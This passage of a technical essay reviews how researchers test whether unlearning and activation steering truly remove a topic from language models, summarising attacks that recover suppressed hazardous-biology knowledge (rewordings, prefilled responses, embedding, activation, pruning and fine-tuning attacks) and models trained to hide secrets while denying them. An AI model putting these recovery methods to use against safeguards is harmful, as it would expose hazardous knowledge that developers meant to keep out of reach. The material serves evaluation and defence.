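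A developer can also fit the suppression to the prompt set without meaning to. Suppose they try 20 combinations of layer and strength on the same 100 prompts, and every combination has a true leak rate of 2%. Each has a 13% chance of showing no leaks. If the results were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one combination shows no leaks. The real chance is lower because similar settings tested on the same prompts give correlated results, but the developer would still tend to choose a setting that showed few leaks by chance.

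A developer might also fit the vector to the prompts deliberately, by adding every leaking prompt to its training data and retraining until none of them leak. This is a sensible way to improve the system, but the final result then covers prompts the developer has already fixed. Choosing the steering strength on one half of the prompts and reporting results on the other half, as in the RePS experiments, protects against a strength that happens to work on the prompts used to choose it. It gives less protection against a vector fitted to a particular template if both halves use that template.

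Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) report this kind of selection in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. For the models they trained themselves, they chose the settings that most lowered accuracy on the test questions while least harming general knowledge. A low score on those questions therefore partly reflects the selection, and their further attacks are a better test. *REBEL* (2026), an automated search method, adapted its prompts to models that had done well on static prompts and recovered much of the supposedly forgotten content.

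### Eight unlearning methods and a list of rewordings

Most studies that compare fixed questions with harder tests use unlearned models, whose developers changed the weights. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They used four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. Another model rewrote the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, or replaced their technical terms. The researchers also put unrelated text before the original questions.

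They scored each answer in two ways, by the letter the model wrote and by which of the four letters had the highest logit. The second score gives an answer even when the model writes something other than one of those letters. The table uses it for two methods on Zephyr. ELM trains a model away from words that signal expertise in the subject, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the subject. The averages are calculated from the published results for each rewording.

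| Method | Original questions | Average over rewordings | Highest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 30% | 33% | 57% |
| RMU | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The two methods tie on the original questions and differ by three points on average, but their highest scores are 24 points apart. ELM's highest score came from putting unrelated Hindi text before the question, which brought accuracy most of the way back to the original model's 66.5%. The same text raised ELM's accuracy to between 47% and 59% on the Mistral and Llama models.

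Jang and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct answer from the activations. The probes succeeded on the ELM model when the Hindi text was present, but recovered nothing meaningful from the RMU model.

Rewording made little difference to RMU or to two other methods, PB&J and RR, and all three kept the models' general abilities roughly intact. Four more methods (TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and a variant of RMU) also resisted the rewordings but lowered general ability, so some of their resistance may come from damage to the model. The test of general ability had only 100 questions, so that comparison is rough.

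RMU's result is also uncertain, because some knowledge may remain that doesn't show in the overall score. On the original questions, the model wrote a valid letter only 37% of the time. It was right on 39% of those questions, compared with 25% of the rest.

The researchers chose their rewordings in advance and didn't revise them after seeing the responses. The 57% is therefore the worst result from a fixed list, and an adaptive search might have found a worse one. Even so, looking at each rewording separately exposed a weakness that barely showed in the average.

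### Attacks at different access levels

Diamant and colleagues report the worst result from several attacks instead of an average. They applied five unlearning methods to a Llama and a Zephyr model and tested them on the same kind of biology questions. Two of the attacks used other models to write and refine the prompts, and needed only the unlearned model's responses. A third needed access to the model's weights because it used gradients, which show how each change to the input would affect the output.

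| Model | Method | Plain questions | Better of the two prompt-only attacks | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | RMU | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama | ELM | 33% | 26% | 49% |
| Llama | NPO | 29% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama | SimNPO | 26% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama | OrthoGrad | 27% | 25% | 62% |
| Zephyr | RMU | 32% | 31% | 36% |
| Zephyr | ELM | 27% | 54% | 49% |
| Zephyr | NPO | 25% | 27% | 52% |
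| Zephyr | SimNPO | 46% | 34% | 41% |
| Zephyr | OrthoGrad | 31% | 30% | 47% |

Before unlearning, the Llama model scored 69% and the Zephyr model 66%. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO scored nearly the same on plain questions, but the gradient attack recovered most of the accuracy lost under SimNPO and almost none of that lost under RMU.

The main score in the paper is the highest across all the attacks, whatever access they needed. By that score, four of the five methods fail on Llama. But neither of the prompt-only attacks, the kind available to people who reach a service only through a text box, raised accuracy much above guessing on any of the Llama models. The clear failure using prompts alone was ELM on Zephyr, where accuracy rose from 27% to 54%. The main score also leaves out the plain questions, which a worst case should include. As a result, SimNPO on Zephyr gets a "worst case" of 41%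 even though it answered 46% of the plain questions correctly.

The researchers also weakened ELM's suppression on Zephyr without any search. They put ordinary school and college biology questions with their answers before the test question, and accuracy rose to 56%. This result and Jang and colleagues' result with unrelated text suggest that ELM's suppression on this model depends on what comes before the question.

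RMU's resistance came with a loss of other knowledge. Diamant and colleagues used a language model to help write 100 safe questions on neighbouring areas of biology. RMU lowered the Llama model's accuracy on them from 100% to 26%, about the level of guessing, and its general-knowledge score fell from 60% to 40%. On Zephyr, general knowledge barely changed, but accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell from 98% to 47%. A search can recover little from a model that has lost most of its knowledge of biology.

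The researchers also tried an automated prompt generator in which one model writes a prompt, another scores the response, and the first revises the prompt. The generator sometimes included the answer in the prompt, which they could check for, but it also included indirect clues. They couldn't reliably distinguish responses that relied on these clues from real recovery, so they dropped the generator. The prompt-only attack that reached 54% on ELM also uses model-written prompts, which would be worth checking for clues too.

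### Refined prompts against four unlearning methods

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's fictitious authors, then used four methods (NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU) to make it forget two of them (1%). NPO and SimNPO train the model against the answers it should forget. AltPO does the same and also rewards plausible alternative answers.

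A separate model then wrote prompts for each of the 40 questions about the two authors, using eight styles such as role-play, multiple choice and sentence completion. If a prompt failed, the system revised it and tried again. A judge scored from 0 to 1 how much of the reference answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leak rate after refinement |
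|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions matches that of a model trained without the two authors, and higher is better. None of the methods did well in this test. The best, NPO, was only 15 points below the model with no unlearning.

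The gap between the two columns probably overstates what refinement achieved. Forget quality is a statistical comparison, not a leak rate, so a high value doesn't mean that few responses will leak. The prompt style that asks the question directly leaked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. The results give only one rate per style, measured after refinement, so they don't show how many leaks came on the first attempt.

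The judge may also be unreliable. One person checked ten responses and disagreed with the judge on three. In one case, the model gave the wrong occupations for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. Ten hand-picked responses are too few to estimate the judge's error rate. The leak rates also need to be compared with those of a model not trained on the two authors, because some of its guesses could count as leaks.

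The leaks also differed between methods. Gupta and colleagues compared leakage scores across the 320 combinations of question and style, and correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. Knowing which combinations leaked strongly from one model therefore did little to predict which would leak from another. A fixed prompt set collected from an earlier system's failures may miss those of a new one.

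Plain translations of the questions into seven languages leaked only 2.95% of the time. The researchers warn against comparing that figure directly with the others, because they measured it by word overlap with the reference answer. Word overlap could also miss a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese unless someone translated it first.

RMU held up well in both biology studies but was the least resistant method here. The studies differ in their models, training settings, kinds of question and scoring, so robustness in one setup may not carry over to another. Applying these findings to steering requires a further inference. Steering leaves all the knowledge in the weights, so a search has more to find, but it also acts on the activations during every response, which may make the topic harder to bring out.

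### Steering and unfamiliar attacks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tested steering itself. They argue that an intervention that targets the right concept should work on unfamiliar attacks as well as on the kind of request used to develop it. If steering removed the model's use of the concept of apple trees, for example, it should work whether the user asks in plain English or through an elaborate story.

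Their concept was harmfulness. They first measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, then on six unfamiliar kinds of attack. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. CAST steers only when the activation resembles the target concept. ACE combines projection with addition. LoFiT adds trained vectors to the activations.

| Method | Plain requests | Average of six unfamiliar attacks | Highest of the six |
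|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 2.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% |
| ACE | 3.2% | 9.3% | 27.0% |
| LoFiT, ordinary training data | 2.5% | 44.9% | 77.0% |
| LoFiT, COCA training data | 0.0% | 10.4% | 36.0% |

The paper proposes COCA, short for concept concentration, which rewrites the training responses so that the model first names any harmful concepts in the request and then decides whether to answer. This is meant to gather the concept into a simpler part of the activation space, where steering can reach it.

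CAST's jump from 2.0% to 40.5% is direct evidence that steering can do well on familiar prompts and badly on others. CAST's trigger may be part of the reason, since an unfamiliar request might not resemble the concept closely enough to switch the steering on. Failure on unfamiliar attacks suggests that the intervention missed part of the concept, but resisting them doesn't show that it found the whole concept. ACE resisted most of the attacks, yet the model's average score on mathematics and coding was 7.3%, compared with 43.9% under CAST. The attacks came from existing collections and methods, so a search fitted to each steered model could have found more that worked.

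Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that perfect erasure is impossible when a concept is not linear, unless it destroys all the other information too. The theorem concerns an activation h with finite variance and a label, such as "apple trees" or "other", that is statistically related to it. An erasure function r must make its output completely independent of the label. The theorem measures the damage by the average squared change, with an optional weighting of the directions:

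J(r) = E‖r(h) − h‖²

It states that replacing every activation with the overall mean does the least damage, and that any function preserving some variation does more. If that were true, no perfect erasure could keep useful information and do less damage than wiping everything.

The proof mistakenly treats the erased activation as constant once the label is known. Independence requires only that the erased activations have the same distribution for every label, and they can still vary among activations with the same label. In a small counterexample to the theorem, an activation has two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the topic is present when they match. No straight line separates the two groups, so the concept is not linear. The erasure function keeps the first number and sets the second to zero.

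| Activation | Topic present | After erasure | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Yes | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | No | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | No | (−1, 0) | 1 |

Both erased values are equally common with and without the topic, so they give no information about it. The erasure keeps the first number, and the average squared change is 1. Replacing everything with the mean, (0, 0), gives a squared change of 2, which is worse.

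How much information can survive the erasure of a concept depends on how closely that information is tied to the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies the maximum that can survive and gives a function that achieves perfect erasure under stated conditions. These include knowing the distribution of the activations, which must have finitely many possible values. According to the paper, this distribution may be hard to estimate from few samples, so perfect erasure may be impossible in practice. Regardless of the theorem, the experiments with CAST still count against steering on familiar prompts alone.

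### Finding topics that nobody listed

A search can also look for topics to test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a crawler that finds topics a model refuses to discuss. The crawler starts from a generic phrase and supplies the opening of the model's response so that the model continues with a list of sensitive terms. After removing duplicates, it has the model write six requests for help for each remaining term, and counts the term as refused if at least half of them fail. Refused terms become starting points for the next round.

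They tested the search on Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, it found 31 topics according to the abstract, but the results by category add up to 30, a recall of 83%. The search added little on this model, since asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts.

The crawler added more for a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. Perplexity had tested its model with a fixed benchmark and found no remaining censorship. The crawler still found refusals that matched Chinese government censorship, though it tested a quantized copy, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. The benchmark may have missed these refusals, or the lower precision may have brought them back. Either way, the developer should test the version that users will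 run.

The crawler looks for refusals rather than leaks, so it doesn't measure suppression directly. A developer could adapt the idea by starting from apple trees, collecting related terms such as grafting, cider and codling moth, and checking whether requests about each one bring the topic back. Rager and colleagues found that putting each term into a simple template missed some refusals that appeared when the model wrote a full request around the term. The crawler also has to supply the opening of the model's response, which a tester limited to ordinary prompts can't do.

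### When the search has no limit

A developer who uses adaptive testing can make a limited claim that names the access level, the search method and the budget. For example, the developer could report that a particular search method, using only prompts and 1,000 attempts per question, got the model to discuss apple trees on 3 of 200 questions. Critics can object that every system fails given unlimited attempts, so the test can't tell good suppression from bad. That objection applies to the broader claim that no input will ever produce the topic, since someone could paste an article about apple trees into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

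Claims of this kind can distinguish between systems. RMU on the Llama model stayed close to chance even under the gradient attack, while SimNPO rose to 60%. The attack budget should match the risk. A gardening shop that wants its chatbot to avoid a competitor's apple trees may need to withstand only a few casual attempts, but a developer who says that a topic is gone from a public service should expect someone to spend days trying to recover it.

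The result still depends on the searcher's skill. A confirmed leak proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search shows only that this method found no leak within its budget. A developer can learn more from failed searches by running several different kinds with the same budget each, including at least one designed by people who know how the steering works and are trying to make it fail.

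## Elicitation methods that go beyond prompts

When a prompt search fails, either the steered system can't write about apple trees or nobody has found a prompt that makes it do so. Testers with more access to the system can look for the topic in other ways.

A developer who claims only that prompts won't bring the topic out doesn't have to pass all of these tests. But access beyond prompts is irrelevant only if nobody covered by the claim has it. The table shows who could use each method on a deployed system, and whether the steering is running while they use it.

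| Method | Who could use it | Is the steering running? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling, partly written responses | Customers of services that offer these options; anyone with the weights | Yes, unless the tester holds the weights |
| Optimised input embeddings | Anyone with the weights; auditors with inside access | Only if the tester keeps it on |
| Reading activations with a probe | Anyone with the weights; auditors with inside access | Only if the tester keeps it on |
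| Changing activations | Anyone with the weights; auditors with inside access | The tester can cancel it |
| Compressing the weights | The developer, the hosting company, anyone with the weights | Yes on a service; otherwise optional |
| Fine-tuning | Customers of services that offer it; anyone with the weights | Yes on a service; otherwise optional |

### Changed sampling and partly written responses

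Customers of some services can raise the temperature, draw many responses to one prompt, or write the opening of a response for the model to continue.

A model writes each token based on the text before it. If suppression works mainly by turning the first few words into a refusal, a tester can get past it by supplying the start of a reply that already discusses the topic. Steering usually acts on later tokens too, so a supplied opening doesn't switch it off. If the model still continues with the topic, the tester has shown that text alone can overcome the suppression. If it doesn't, the result supports the claim that customers who can supply openings can't bring the topic back that way, but only for the kinds of opening the tester tried.

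*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on models trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without naming it. Another follows an encoded instruction but won't reveal it. The last answers personal questions as though it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

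A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange in which the user asked for it directly. The researchers then gave the auditor the output of one elicitation method and measured how much its guesses improved.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| A response at high temperature | 2% | 23 | 60% |
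| A response after many examples of revealed secrets | 2% | 18 | 56% |
| A partly written response | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| The model's version of the user's next message | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| A response written with noise in the activations | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| Likely next words, read from a middle layer | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features | 1% | 26 | 87% |

The hidden-instruction column gives an average similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. The other two columns give the share of correct guesses, and chance is 50% for gender.

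Partly written responses almost always exposed two of the secrets but almost never exposed the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that training had strongly suppressed that word in English. They succeeded notably more often when they also asked for it in another language. A tester who tried only English could have concluded that the model didn't know the word, even though the model was giving hints about it.

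Asking the model to write the user's next message worked slightly better than writing part of the model's response for it. The rationale is that a model trained to keep secrets when it writes as the assistant may still reveal them when it writes as the user. A steering vector applied at every token is active in both roles, but an engineer who built the vector only from assistant responses should check that it also works on other text.

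The researchers put these secrets into the models with one short round of training, so the secrets may be easier to extract than knowledge from a model's original training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies models whose developers suppressed topics before releasing them. Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information.

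The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept 100 that the larger of two Qwen3 models answered least accurately. They tuned the methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. They collected ten responses to each question, and a judge compared the responses with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

Three methods most reliably increased truthful responses:

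- Sampling without the chat template, which means leaving out the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that the model continues a plain document.
- Few-shot prompting, in which the prompt starts with 16 truthful answers that the same model gave to unrelated questions.
- Fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty that have nothing to do with the censored subjects.

Partly written responses also brought out more facts, but on the smaller model they increased false statements too. Asking the model for honesty in the system prompt, applying steering vectors for honesty, and removing a refusal direction from the weights were not among the most reliable methods. No method eliminated all false responses. The best ones also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

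The ranking depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers to ones the models always refused. They expect that removing the refusal direction would have easily outperformed the other methods on the refused questions. A developer who tests steering should check what the suppressed system does when someone asks about apple trees. If it changes the subject, a method that only defeats refusals may find nothing.

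The study also measures success differently from a leak test. Casademunt and colleagues wanted true statements, so they counted a false answer about the protests as a failure, but a developer trying to keep the subject out of the output entirely would count it as a leak.

### Optimised input embeddings

A model turns each token in the prompt into a vector called an embedding. Someone who runs the model can skip that step and feed in any vectors. An optimiser can then adjust the numbers in those vectors a little at a time, instead of swapping whole tokens, until the topic appears in the output. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, adding 20 vectors gives the optimiser 81,920 numbers to adjust.

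A successful search over embeddings shows that some input brings the topic out, but it may be impossible to type that input, because most sequences of embeddings don't correspond to any text. A failed search is stronger evidence that the topic is gone than an equally good text search that fails, because the search space includes every text prompt of that length and many other inputs. A failure still isn't proof, since optimisers can get stuck before they find a working input.

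*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) included this method in a large comparison. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions per method at different points in training. Adding one published model gave them 65 models meant to have forgotten hazardous biology. They tried five attacks through text and six that changed embeddings, activations or weights, then measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

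Each embedding attack had to find a single set of added vectors that worked across all the questions. Otherwise, the optimiser could have found a different set for each question that pushed the model towards the right letter, and the resulting accuracy would not have measured what the model knew.

Models vulnerable to embedding attacks tended to be vulnerable to text attacks too, so embedding attacks can help identify weak models before anyone finds a prompt that works. The relationship was weaker for a separate set of text attacks that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from most of the research team.

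When steering is applied at run time, the tester should leave it on. The test then covers the steering itself, and a success shows that some input can elicit the topic despite the steering vector.

### Reading the topic from activations

A probe, the classifier described earlier as a source of steering vectors, can also test for suppression. High accuracy on new texts shows that information about the topic is present at the chosen layer, but not that the model will use it or could write an accurate paragraph about pruning.

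A failed probe is weak evidence that the topic is gone, because the model may not have been representing it at that moment. In the secret-word experiment, an auditor who read likely next words from a middle layer guessed correctly 84% of the time when the model was giving a hint, compared with 42% from the hint alone. When a user demanded the word outright, the same method reached only 4%, since the model could refuse without representing the word.

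The tester also needs a control, since some readings would point to the topic in any model. Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original model, before the secret-word training. The auditor's success fell to 19%, below the 42% it achieved without any readings, because the irrelevant words misled it. In an early draft of the study, readings from the secret-keeping model worked unrealistically well because the small, narrow training sets had biased its activations towards the secret. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

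### What linear erasure guarantees

Sometimes a developer can guarantee that a linear probe will fail. Suppose that the mean activation is the same vector μ for texts about apple trees and for other texts. A linear probe gives each activation h the score w · h + b, and training chooses w and b to minimise a loss L that depends on the score and the label y. The usual losses are convex in the score, and for a convex function the average of the losses is at least the loss at the average score:

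E[L(w · h + b, y) | y] ≥ L(w · μ + b, y)

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every text the same score. No linear probe trained on the activations can achieve a lower loss. The LEACE method (Belrose et al., 2023) is based on this result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes LEACE as a closed-form way to remove the subspace that linear classifiers use.

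Projecting out the difference of means has the same effect on the developer's own texts. In the apple-tree example from the beginning, both means are (0.16, −0.12) after projection. A linear probe trained on those projected activations would learn nothing.

The guarantee applies only to linear probes and to the texts from which the developer estimated the means. The means for cider recipes or Polish gardening advice may still differ. In the earlier example, the topic is present when two numbers, each 1 or −1, match. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), but multiplying the numbers identifies the topic every time. Even a straight line can label 75% of the four points correctly by separating (1, 1) from the rest, because the theorem concerns training loss, not accuracy. Later layers of the model aren't linear, so they can use information that a linear probe at this layer would miss.

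### Concepts that stay readable when the model avoids them

Psychologists have found that people told not to think about a white bear tend to think about it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They used 17 concept categories and 136 prompt templates, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each template had five versions. One left the concept out, one asked for it, one forbade it by name, one forbade it by description, and one forbade something unrelated.

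The model named the concept in 48.3% of responses when the prompt asked for it, in 10% when the prompt left it out, and in none when the prompt forbade it. But a probe could still easily detect the forbidden concept inside the model. Averaged over all token positions at the layer with the largest effect, the probe's score was 0.76 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.16 when the prompt left it out, and 0.79 when the prompt forbade it.

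These experiments are poor evidence about steering because they suppressed the concept by instruction. A prompt that says not to mention white bears contains the words "white bear", and an average over all positions includes those words. Forbidding a description such as "a large white arctic mammal" has the same problem, because the description also evokes the concept. When the researchers read only the last token, the largest difference was smaller, 0.67 against 0.39, and it faded in the deeper layers. Steering adds no words to the prompt, so a steered model that gets a neutral question may not show this trace.

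When a prompt banned a concept, the model's responses were only slightly closer in meaning to that concept than when the prompt didn't mention it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and can't tell whether the readable concept affects the output or helps the model to obey. The model probably has to keep some record of a banned concept to avoid it.

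### Why readable information may not drive the output

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes what the model writes. They started from the difference of means, Δμ, and adjusted it for how widely activations vary within each group:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives a direction suited to detection.

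Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and that texts about apple trees average 2 higher on both. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. With λ = 0, the best probe's direction is proportional to (2/16, 2/1) = (0.125, 2), so the probe relies almost entirely on the second number, which separates the groups more reliably. The difference of means is (2, 2), which changes both numbers equally. If later layers use the first number to determine whether the model writes about apples, moving activations along the probe's direction barely changes that number.

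The researchers compared directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed unrelated text equally, because otherwise the most disruptive direction might have seemed to steer best. They tested ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of these, the best steering directions lay at least as far towards the difference of means as the best probing directions.

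The best probe's steering effect relative to the difference of means depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, its effect was 99% to 111% as large.

A developer can therefore be misled by a probe in two ways. The probe may detect apple trees with 97% accuracy from a signal that has little influence on the output. The developer may also project out the probe's direction and see the probe fail, but leave intact whatever leads the model to write about orchards. Sadeghi and Becker did not test suppression or topics of this kind, but their result is reason enough to check every internal reading against the text the model writes.

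### Changing activations directly

Leaving the steering on and disturbing the activations elsewhere is more informative than adding the steering vector back, which would only confirm that the weights still hold the topic. If a small disturbance at another layer makes the model discuss apple trees again, the suppression depends on the activations staying close to those the developer saw.

One such method adds random noise to try to disrupt whatever hides the topic. It had little effect on the secret-keeping models, and the small gains came mostly from less coherent text that happened to contain clues. Failing to elicit a topic with random noise is therefore very weak evidence that steering has removed it. A perturbation chosen by an optimiser is a harder test. Che and colleagues included one in their comparison and found that its success, like that of embedding attacks, tended to correlate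 with the success of text attacks.

Eliciting a topic through activations, as these tests do, may not show that anybody could elicit it through text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce.

The proof starts from the fact that prompts are countable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, but their activations are only isolated points in a continuous space. To show that a steered activation misses all of these points, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the natural activation for another as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or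 zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero therefore shows that the weights for which the two activations coincide have probability zero.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model uses smooth activation functions, such as GELU.
- Training began from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and ran for a finite number of steps.
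- The computer calculates with exact real numbers, whereas real models round them.
- The steering vector is random, or is a difference of means from at least two texts of each kind.
- Only an exact match counts. The theorem doesn't say how close a prompt could come.

The researchers prove that when a vector is designed to make the two runs match at one token, the runs almost surely diverge at the next.

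They also tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. It failed in the same way on a model with weights rounded to 4 bits, a case that the theorem doesn't cover. In another experiment, they filled the prompt with examples of the behaviour that steering produced. With 32 or more examples, the model began to copy the behaviour, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

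That last result also shows the limits of the objection, because the prompts produced similar behaviour by a different internal route. A prompt doesn't have to reproduce the activations exactly to bring out the topic. The theorem's own starting point, an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations, leads to the same conclusion. Two wordings of one question about apple trees will almost surely produce different activations, yet both get an answer about apple trees.

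Even so, the paper is right that an attack's success through activations doesn't show that an attack through text would succeed. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, supplying the first word of the response raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. On a version trained to withstand altered activations, supplying the first word never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Judged by the steering results alone, the two models would look almost equally easy to attack.

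An activation test may put the model in a state that no prompt could reach, so recovering knowledge this way doesn't show that a prompt could recover it too. The result still counts against a claim of removal that covers activation tests, because a model that never learned about apple trees would have no such knowledge for the tester to bring back. If the claim covers only prompts, a success through activations is a reason to search harder with text, and the developer should report the two results separately.

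### Compressing the weights

Companies often make a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights (quantisation) or setting the less important ones to zero (pruning). Neither method is meant as an attack, but both can undo suppression that consists of small changes to the weights. Suppose unlearning lowered a weight from 0.54 to 0.47, and quantisation rounds to the nearest quarter. Both values become 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation revealed information that researchers had assumed the model had forgotten.

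Che and colleagues tested only one form of compression, pruning. Models that were vulnerable to their pruning attack also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks that don't use gradients. Vulnerability to pruning was also related to vulnerability to the UK AI Security Institute's secret attacks, more strongly than vulnerability to embedding and activation attacks was. Pruning teaches the model nothing about the topic, so if the topic returns after pruning, it must already have been in the weights. If it doesn't return, the developer has evidence only about that kind and degree of compression.

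Run-time steering makes no weight changes that compression could undo. However, compression slightly alters the activations, so a steering vector computed on the full model may fit the compressed one less well. If a hosting company will compress the model, the developer should build the vector and run the prompt set on the compressed version.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, was the most effective way to recover knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed from the 65 models. The table gives biology accuracy for the best version from each unlearning method, where guessing would score 25%. Fluency is a score from 0 to 1 for long written answers.

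| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best attack on embeddings, activations or weights | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU variant | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
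| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Text attacks raised accuracy by only one or two points for RR and PB&J, which made both methods look almost perfect. Attacks with access to the model's internals more than doubled accuracy for both. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

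TAR resisted the fine-tuning attacks best, and only one of nine raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the model could barely write fluent text, so its resistance doesn't show that its developers removed biology and kept everything else.

Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could help predict the success of text attacks that nobody has invented yet. They fine-tuned each model on biology papers in two ways, adjusting either all the weights or a small set of added ones, and took the better result. It matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on 60. A developer could therefore treat accuracy after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a skilled prompter might recover.

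The estimate did not hold for the other five models. The 65 models also aren't independent tests, because they all descend from one Llama model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. A future text attack could be stronger than any in the study.

If fine-tuning brings the topic back, the suppression is shallow, provided that the training examples didn't teach the topic. Biology papers might teach it, which is one reason the researchers also fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. A failure to recover the topic this way supports a stronger claim of removal than a failed prompt search does, as long as the model still works and the tester has tried several datasets and training settings.

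These tests are irrelevant for a steered model that anyone can download, because people can recover the topic of apple trees by running the model without the steering.

Fine-tuning matters more when the developer has built the suppression into the weights. Engineers can do this by projecting the topic's direction out of the weights, so that no layer can write along it. This leaves no intervention to switch off, but more training could restore the direction or teach the model to express the topic along another one. The models without a refusal direction in the censorship study were edited this way.

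Steering may also fail when a service lets customers fine-tune a model and then applies the steering vector to the result. The customer can't remove the vector, but training changes how the model represents apple trees, so the old vector may no longer point in the right direction. This could happen by accident, for example if a garden centre trained the model on its plant catalogue. The developer can test for this by fine-tuning the model on several ordinary datasets and running the same prompts after each round with the steering on. If leaks increase, the service could compute a new vector for each customer's model and test it before that customer's users get access.

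## When elicitation supplies the content it seems to recover

Suppose a tester gets a steered model to write an accurate paragraph about apple trees and concludes that steering hadn't removed the topic. Diamant and colleagues state the rule behind this conclusion: if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should be able to recover it, so a successful recovery shows that the content was only suppressed. The rule holds only if the content came from the model. If the tester pastes an article about apple trees into the prompt and the model summarizes it, the summary doesn't show that the model retained the topic.

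Content can also come from outside the model in less obvious ways:

- The prompt may contain a clue, as with the automated prompt generator that Diamant and colleagues dropped.
- An optimised input may encode the answer, because the optimiser adjusted it until the answer appeared.
- Fine-tuning data may teach the topic, or just teach the model to do better on the test.
- The model may guess correctly, or work out the answer from related knowledge.

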